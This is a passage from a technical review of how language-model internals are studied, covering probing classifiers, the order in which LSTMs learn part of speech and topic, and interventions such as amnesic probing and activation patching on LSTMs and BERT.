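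Probing the network before training and at several points in the first epoch could distinguish between the two explanations. If the untrained network scored nearly as well as the trained one, the probes would be insensitive. If accuracy started low and rose quickly, the tags would have become decodable early. Zhang and Bowman's results suggest that the answer would depend on the amount of labelled text, since training the LSTM made a large difference to their probes' accuracy only when labels were scarce. The flat curves are therefore a good reason to use fewer labels or a measure such as code length, but they do not show that probes cannot detect learning.

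### Possible reasons for the order

If the order is real, it may reflect how often each kind of information helps. Knowing which part of speech is likely next helps at every word, and the last word or two are often enough to predict it. Topic helps mainly with content words, and the evidence for it may lie several sentences back. Saphra describes a related result by Saxe and colleagues (2019), who proved that a two-layer linear network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones. For example, it separates plants from animals before it separates birds from other animals. Gradient descent learns broad distinctions fastest because they account for more of the variation in the data. The difference between nouns and prepositions is similarly broad for a language model, although no such proof covers LSTMs.

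Saphra and Lopez considered two further explanations, which make opposite predictions. Syntax might be a scaffold that the model needs before it can learn meaning and topic. Alternatively, part of speech might slow the learning of rarer and more ambiguous features, which Combes and colleagues (2018) call gradient starvation. In image classifiers, for example, brightening the pictures according to their class delayed the learning of the natural features that distinguish the classes.

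A small example shows how starvation works. Suppose a network gives the correct answer with probability $\sigma(a+b)$, where $a$ is the contribution of an easy feature and $b$ that of a hard one. The gradient on each contribution has size $1-\sigma(a+b)$, which is 0.5 when both are zero. Once $a$ has reached 4.6 while $b$ is still zero, the probability is 0.99 and the gradient on $b$ is 0.01, so the hard feature learns at a fiftieth of its original speed.

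Part of speech alone doesn't come close to solving next-word prediction. Even when a model correctly predicts that the next word is a noun, thousands of nouns remain possible, and topic can help narrow them down. Starvation is therefore a less convincing explanation for language than for the brightened images, where the easy feature alone was enough. It could still affect meanings that matter only in a few contexts.

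Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by penalising a language model for encoding part of speech. The model should then learn topic later or less well if syntax helps it learn topic, but sooner if learning part of speech hinders learning topic. Saphra and Lopez suggested an intervention of this kind as future work.

The revised paper adds a third possibility, that a language model's memory for content words may grow during training and improve its representation of topic. This is based on the finding by Khandelwal and colleagues that LSTMs use content words from further back than function words. They studied trained models, so their experiments cannot confirm that the memory grows. Running their deletion tests on a snapshot from every epoch would show whether it does. If deleting distant content words did little harm early in training and more harm later, topic similarity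 and the use of distant context would at least rise together.

### Learning long patterns from short ones

*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (Saphra and Lopez, 2020) investigated the scaffolding idea with a different kind of experiment, designed to find out whether an LSTM merely learns short patterns first or also builds longer patterns out of them.

They needed a way to measure how far two groups of words combine inside the network. An existing method, contextual decomposition, estimates the part of a recurrent vector that comes from a chosen group of words alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the parts from two groups, and $h_{A\cup B}$ is the part from both together, their interdependence is

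$$
DI(A,B)=\frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B}-(h_A+h_B)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert_2}
$$

Suppose $h_A=(1,0)$ and $h_B=(0,1)$, which add up to $(1,1)$. If the joint part is also $(1,1)$, the score is 0. If it is $(2,1)$, it differs from the sum by $(1,0)$, and the score is $1/\sqrt{5}\approx 0.45$. Idioms should score high, because the meaning of "piece of cake" (an easy task) does not come from adding up the meanings of its words.

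In English text, word pairs close together in the syntax tree were generally more interdependent than pairs further apart. Words that are neighbours in the tree are often neighbours in the sentence too, so Saphra and Lopez compared only pairs with the same number of words between them. The trend held for both open-class and closed-class words. It shows a link between syntax and how a trained LSTM combines words, but it does not show what the network learned first.

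The experiment on learning used a one-layer LSTM with 200 units and an artificial text of a million tokens, made of 1,000 word types in random order. The text included a rule modelled on "either ... or": an opening symbol, then a span of random words, then a closing symbol. The rule occurred 1,000 times, using 100 different spans ten times each. In one version of the text, the spans occurred only within the rule. In the other, each span also occurred 1,000 times elsewhere, so the network could learn it outside the rule.

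The results were mixed in an informative way:

- On test text with the same spans, the network trained with familiar spans learned to predict the closing symbol faster.
- On test text with new random spans, that network failed to predict the closing symbol, while the network trained with unfamiliar spans could still do so.
- When Saphra and Lopez isolated the effect of the opening symbol alone, they found that the network with familiar spans had nevertheless learned the link between the two symbols earlier.
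- In that network, the opening symbol and the span were also more interdependent, and increasingly so as training went on.

They concluded that the LSTM learned the longer rule faster by merging the opening symbol with a span it already knew, and so came to depend on that span for its prediction.

Saphra and Lopez acknowledge another possible explanation for the faster learning. A network makes large errors on an unfamiliar span, and the gradients from those errors can obscure the weaker signal that links the two symbols. The artificial text makes this concern more serious. If 100 eight-word spans were repeated 1,000 times each, they would fill 800,000 of the million tokens, so the familiar text would be mostly repetition and far easier to predict. The interdependence scores are better evidence for scaffolding, because easier text would not by itself cause the network to merge the opening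 symbol with the span.

Generalizing from this rule to topic is a large step. A phrase between "either" and "or" is part of a longer structure, but a topic isn't built out of phrases in the same way. The words "locomotive" and "platform" suggest trains in any order, even to a reader who can't parse the sentence. Learning parts of speech might still help a model identify which words are worth remembering, but the artificial text contained neither parts of speech nor topics. Saphra wrote in her thesis that the experiment provides no causal evidence about the earlier result. To get that evidence, she would have to disrupt the scaffolding and see whether the language model then learned part of speech and topic in a different order.

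### Later studies of models during training

Researchers have since followed several transformers through training. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) studied ALBERT, which learns by filling in hidden words. It learned to reproduce function words first, then content words, and proper nouns last. This order resembles the contrast between closed and open classes in the Edinburgh gradients. Scores on their probes for linguistic and world knowledge did not generally improve as training continued, so the Edinburgh LSTM is not the only model whose curves stay fairly flat after an early stage.

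Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied a larger set of tests to RoBERTa in *Probing Across Time*. The model acquired linguistic knowledge quickly and stably, learned facts and common sense more slowly, and did not acquire reasoning abilities stably. Neither this study nor the one on ALBERT tested topic. Slow learning of facts does not confirm slow learning of topic, because knowing a fact about Paris is different from recognising that a passage is about travel.

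*Subspace Chronicles*, by Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), probed BERT models on nine tasks, including classifying newsgroup posts by topic. It followed models with five random seeds over two million training steps, measuring how well the probes did and comparing the subspaces (sets of directions) they used for different tasks. The models acquired syntactic knowledge after about 0.5 percent of training, while tasks involving meaning and reasoning benefited from later improvements in the use of long-range context. This makes it more plausible that parts of speech became decodable before the first Edinburgh snapshot, which came after 2 percent of training. The comparison is approximate because the two networks differ in architecture, training task and amount of text.

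Like the probes of Zhang and colleagues, this study uses a different task from the Edinburgh one. It classifies whole newsgroup posts rather than identifying the source article at every word, and BERT reads in both directions. The study tests topic in the ordinary sense more directly than the Edinburgh study does, but it does not replicate the Edinburgh result.

How early a model learns something also depends on what counts as learning it. Saphra discusses an experiment by Warstadt and colleagues (2020) in which RoBERTa had to learn a classification from examples that fitted two rules. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". RoBERTa began to tend to use grammatical rules only after pretraining on between 1 and 30 billion words. A network can therefore encode a grammatical distinction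 long before it tends to use that distinction over a simpler cue.

For recurrent models, the closest recent work is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, which found that predictions follow longer and longer n-grams as training proceeds. It covers transformers and two newer recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. The paper also used the similarity in meaning between a word and its context to explain the models' predictions, which comes close to a measure of topic. But it did not examine the models' layers or use part-of-speech taggers or article labels. It supports a general progression from short patterns to longer ones in recurrent models, but it does not test the order that Saphra and Lopez reported.

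## Whether the model uses the information a tagger finds

A researcher who writes that a layer "encodes part of speech" could mean any of three things:

- A classifier of a stated kind can recover the tag from the layer's vectors.
- The layer's vectors have much the same organisation as those of a network trained to tag.
- The language model's predictions depend on the tag information, so changing that information inside the vectors would change the probabilities of the next word.

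Diagnostic classifiers test whether the tag can be decoded from the language model's representations, and comparisons with a separately trained tagger test whether the two models organise their representations similarly. Neither method changes anything inside the language model, so neither can show that the model's predictions depend on the tag.

Saphra and Lopez treated decodability and organisation as two ends of a spectrum. On the informational view, a layer encodes a property if its vectors contain information about it in any form. On the structural view, the property must correspond to a simple feature of how the vectors are arranged, such as a linear direction. They argued that probes fall between these views and serve neither well, because a probe's accuracy depends on its design, which makes it a poor measure of information, and reveals little about the arrangement. They cited a study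 of translation networks in which a diagnostic classifier often recovered the right tense from the vectors even though the network did not produce it in the translation.

Saphra and Lopez presented the tense result as a weakness of the informational view and recommended SVCCA as a structural alternative. But structural similarity does not show that the model uses the information either, because the SVCCA score is the same whether or not the shared directions affect the softmax layer's output.

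Saphra argued in her thesis that a vector that keeps traces of the whole context will contain information about the tag whether or not the model uses it. Her main criticism was that a probe's accuracy doesn't show how the vectors are organised. For example, training tends to give "philosophy" and "philosophical" similar embeddings because their meanings are related. This makes it harder for a probe to memorise that one is a noun and the other an adjective, so the probe can tag less accurately because of structure that may help the language model.

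### A feature that the network copies and ignores

Suppose a layer has two units. The first helps to choose the next word, and the second is a copy of an input feature, $+1$ after a noun and $-1$ after a verb. The softmax layer gives "cat" the weights $(2,0)$ and "of" the weights $(1,0)$, and there are no other words. If the first unit is 1, the scores are 2 and 1, and the probability of "cat" is

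$$
\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1}\approx 0.73
$$

whatever the second unit contains. A probe can read the tag perfectly from the second unit, yet setting that unit to zero would leave every prediction unchanged. The same would happen if both words had a weight of 5 on the second unit, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

In an LSTM, the output $h^2_t$ feeds into the softmax and also, at the next word, into the gates of the second recurrent layer. A feature that does not affect the current prediction could therefore still affect later ones. To show that the network does not use a feature, a researcher would have to rule out both routes.

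*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that trained networks can encode information irrelevant to their task. In an artificial task, LSTMs had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the answer, but a probe on the network's vectors could tell whether a string contained one considerably more often than chance.

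Across network sizes from 10 to 600 units, accuracy on the main task stayed about the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller networks. Smaller networks may therefore have less capacity for information that the task doesn't require. The Edinburgh language model, with 200 units per layer, is within this range, but its task is so much harder that the comparison is of little use for judging how much spare capacity it has.

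### Networks trained without a contrast in tense

Ravichander and colleagues also tested natural language. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. From a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help distinguish the three answers in this set because it never varied. They made similar sets with only singular subjects and only singular objects.

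For comparison, they trained networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data. They then froze all the networks and trained feedforward probes with 200 hidden units to predict the property. The probes' training and test sentences used different target words, so the probes could not succeed by memorising individual verbs or nouns. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for bidirectional LSTMs that represent a sentence by their final state, and guessing would score 50.

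| Property | Pretrained embeddings, ordinary data | Pretrained embeddings, property constant | Random initial embeddings, ordinary data | Random initial embeddings, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |
| Subject number | 81.5 | 78.9 | 69.1 | 68.8 |
| Object number | 72.7 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 62.0 |

Holding a property constant in the training data changed the probe's accuracy by less than three points in every case. Much of the decodable information came from the pretrained embeddings, which already reflected differences between words such as "walk" and "walked". With randomly initialized embeddings, accuracy fell by about 9 to 17 points but stayed above chance, and whether the property varied in the training data still made little difference.

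The automatic rules used to select sentences by tense agreed with the labels of an existing probing dataset 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have remained in the past-tense set. But the networks trained on that set were slightly better at judging past-tense pairs than those trained on ordinary data (63.9 percent versus 61.1 percent), which supports the claim that they did not need the contrast between tenses.

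The experiment shows that a probe could score high on part of speech even if that information didn't help the model predict the next word. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the information. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether a language model uses part of speech, because knowing which part of speech is likely plausibly does help it predict the next word.

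A network can also contain useful information and still make the wrong prediction. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) trained a network to restore missing Basque suffixes and reports that much of the information needed to choose the right suffix could be decoded even when the network chose a wrong one. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), however, cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which properties that were easier to extract, as measured by shorter code lengths, were more likely to guide a model's predictions. Ease of extraction may therefore be better evidence of use than probe accuracy, though it is still only a correlation.

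### Correcting an LSTM's state with a probe

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses this information by changing one of its vectors and measuring the effect on the output. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) did this with an LSTM language model and subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must agree with the plural "keys", not the nearer singular "cabinet". The model passes the test if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

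Giulianelli and colleagues studied a language model that another group had trained, with two recurrent layers of 650 units. The model chose the right verb in 78.1 percent of 41 natural sentences and in 70.7 percent of 369 nonsense versions. They trained classifiers to predict from the model's states whether the verb was singular or plural. On the second layer's output, the classifiers' average accuracy was 90 percent for sentences in which the model chose the right verb and 62 percent for those in which it chose the wrong one. Classifier accuracy was therefore related to the model's behaviour, unlike in the Basque network.

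They also trained a separate classifier for each position between subject and verb. In the sentences that the language model got wrong, number was already harder to decode at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. They therefore intervened just after the subject:

1. Train four classifiers to predict number, one each for the output and the memory cell of both layers.
2. Run the language model as far as the subject.
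3. Calculate how a small change in each entry of the state would affect the classifier's loss on the correct number, and shift the state in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights of the classifier and the language model stay the same.
4. Let the language model continue from the altered state, and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the shift has a simple form. If $p=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$ is the probability of the correct number, the loss is $-\log p$, and a step of size $\eta$ gives

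$$
h' = h + \eta\,(1-p)\,w
$$

Suppose $h=(-0.5,\,0.4)$, $w=(2,-1)$ and $b=0$. The classifier gives the correct number a probability of $\sigma(-1.4)\approx 0.20$. A step with $\eta=0.5$ moves the state to about $(0.30,\,0.00)$ and raises the probability to 0.65. This changes the classifier's answer, but it may not change the language model's. If the LSTM does not use the direction the classifier found, the altered state will produce the same verb as before.

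Giulianelli and colleagues report that the intervention greatly increased the language model's accuracy on agreement. According to Belinkov, it had only a small effect on general word prediction. The improvement in agreement is good evidence that the LSTM's later processing responds to the direction the classifier found, since the change had to persist across several words to affect the verb.

The researchers supplied the correct grammatical number, so the result does not show that the LSTM would have found it on its own. It also does not show that the LSTM normally depends on this direction more than on others. Grammatical number is also a narrower property than part of speech, since the coarse tags do not separate singular from plural nouns.

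### Removing part of speech from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information about a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. BERT fills in words using context from both sides, and they changed its vectors just before the layer that predicts the word.

The removal starts with a linear probe. For a property with two values, the probe finds a direction $w$, and the researcher subtracts the part of the vector that lies along it:

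$$
\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w
$$

If $h=(3,1)$ and $w=(1,1)$, then $h^\top w=4$, $\lVert w\rVert^2=2$ and $\tilde h=(1,-1)$. Now $w^\top\tilde h=0$ for every word, so the probe can no longer distinguish words along this direction. With more than two labels, the probe has one direction per label, and the researcher removes them all at once.

Other directions may still predict the tag. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the altered vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a linear probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. For 12 coarse parts of speech, this took 20 rounds and removed 240 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

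Removing so many dimensions could worsen any model's predictions, so as a control they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. They counted a property as important only if removing it worsened predictions more than the random removal did. The table shows the results when the word to predict was hidden from BERT, the condition closest to next-word prediction. Before any removal, BERT predicted 57.0 percent of hidden words correctly in the text used for the first three rows and 57.7 percent in the text used for the others.

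| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after random removal (%) | Words correct after targeted removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 84.4 | 240 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 78.3 | 675 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Dependency relation | 71.2 | 820 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of phrase | 85.5 | 35 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
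| End of phrase | 83.2 | 52 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

The coarse parts of speech give the clearest result. Removing random directions lowered performance by 2.4 points, while removing the tag directions lowered it by 23.7. For the fine tags, random removal accounts for 32 of the 51 points lost, so the result is harder to interpret. The dependency figures are uninformative because the procedure removed every dimension.

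Phrase boundaries were about as decodable as coarse parts of speech, yet removing them lowered accuracy by only about a point. When BERT could see the word, removing them raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. With the word visible, they found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the drop in accuracy from removing it, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

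Belinkov contrasts this conclusion with that of Giulianelli and colleagues, who found that probes can identify features the model uses. The two findings are compatible, since a probe for grammatical number found a direction that an LSTM used, while a probe for phrase boundaries found directions that BERT's last layer hardly needed.

### Did the removal take more than the tag?

Properties of words correlate with one another, so directions that predict part of speech may also carry information about meaning or position. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues restored the correct tag by attaching a trainable 32-number code for it to each altered vector, then retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, they took the loss of the tag to be enough to explain the earlier drop.

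With coarse tags, accuracy on hidden words recovered from 33.3 to 66.5 percent, well above the original 57.0. The excess shows a weakness in the check, because the correct tag of a hidden word gives BERT a hint it did not have before, which could also make up for the loss of other information. Retraining also helps by itself. When the word was visible, attaching tags to unaltered vectors and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The check is more convincing when accuracy does not recover. With dependency relations, accuracy recovered only to 20.5 percent, so the removal had clearly destroyed other information.

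Another difficulty is that these vectors are so close to the output. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a vector that identifies the word also largely identifies its tag. Removing everything that predicts the tag will therefore tend to make the word harder to predict. The same would probably be true of a word's first letter. Removing all the directions that predict the letter would very likely lower accuracy, and restoring the letter information would help, but few people would conclude from this that BERT chooses a first letter as a step towards choosing a word.

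The experiment therefore shows that word prediction depends on directions that carry tag information, but not that BERT has a separate representation of part of speech that it uses. Removing the tag information from an earlier layer, or from an LSTM's state several words before the prediction, would test this better.

The absence of damage is also hard to interpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a network may hold the same information in several places or reach the same output by another route. And the procedure targets only information that a linear probe can find.

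### States the network would never produce

An altered vector may be unlike any that occurred in training, in which case the network's response to it could reveal little about how the network normally works. For example, an LSTM's output is $o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$, so every entry lies between $-1$ and $1$. If an entry is 0.9 and a gradient step adds 0.4, the result is 1.3, which no LSTM output can contain. The next gates still process this value, but they were not trained on any like it.

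Removing random directions also produces unusual vectors, but in BERT it did much less damage than removing the coarse part-of-speech tags. This comparison is only a partial control, because the directions a probe selects may carry more of the vectors' variance than random ones do. Removing the probe's directions could therefore distort the vectors more even if part of speech had no special role.

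The objection that an intervention may simply distort the model's state has less force against the LSTM experiment. A badly distorted state would probably make predictions worse in general, but the correction improved agreement and had little effect on other predictions. Worse predictions after an intervention are therefore harder to interpret than a specific improvement in the predicted direction.

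Researchers can reduce the problem by taking the new values from a real sentence, a method called activation patching. Suppose the language model reads "The keys" and "The key", producing the vectors $h_A$ and $h_B$ at the noun. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that a probe for number uses, the patched vector is

$$
\tilde h_B = h_B + P(h_A-h_B)
$$

One test replaces the number component of the vector for "key" with that of "keys" and keeps the rest. If "are" becomes more likely than "is", the component affects the language model's prediction. The model produces both parts of the vector in normal operation, although the combination may be new.

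Barez and colleagues warn that even a successful intervention can affect several features at once, or work through a pathway the network does not normally use for the task. Directions found on one kind of text may also fail on another.

An intervention also becomes less informative as the researcher gains freedom in choosing what to change. In the extreme case, Sutter and colleagues proved that with arbitrarily complex maps, almost any network can appear to implement almost any algorithm. Linear projection and patching remove much of this freedom, but the researcher still chooses the layer, the word position and the number of directions. It would be safer to make those choices on one set of sentences and test them on another, then repeat the search on an untrained network.

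An experiment also has to measure the effect on the model's own predictions. Starace and colleagues subtracted one category's average vector from the vectors of another and measured the effect on a probe, so their result doesn't show whether the transformer uses the categories.

### Testing topic in a recurrent model

Giulianelli and colleagues changed grammatical number in an LSTM, and Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties and named entities from a transformer. Neither of these two main interventions concerned topic. The nearest evidence about topic in recurrent models comes from Khandelwal and colleagues, who found that an LSTM's predictions became worse when they deleted distant content words from the input. The LSTM evidently used those words, but the deletion does not show which layer carried the information or whether an article classifier would detect it.

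Repeated projection would work badly with the Edinburgh article labels. A linear probe for 100 articles has 100 directions, so two rounds could remove everything from a layer of 200 units, as happened with dependency relations in BERT. A probe that only separates articles about pets from articles about trains, for example, would be more practical.

A researcher could find the direction in the second recurrent layer that separates texts about trains from texts about pets, then copy the value along that direction from a train text into a pet text. If the language model uses topic in this form, "locomotive" should become more likely relative to "kitten", while the probability of "the" should hardly change. The researcher would have to patch the memory cell as well as the output, since the cell could otherwise restore the old topic at the next word. Later content words about pets would also restore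 the old topic, so the effect should be strongest soon after the patch unless the researcher repeats it at every word.
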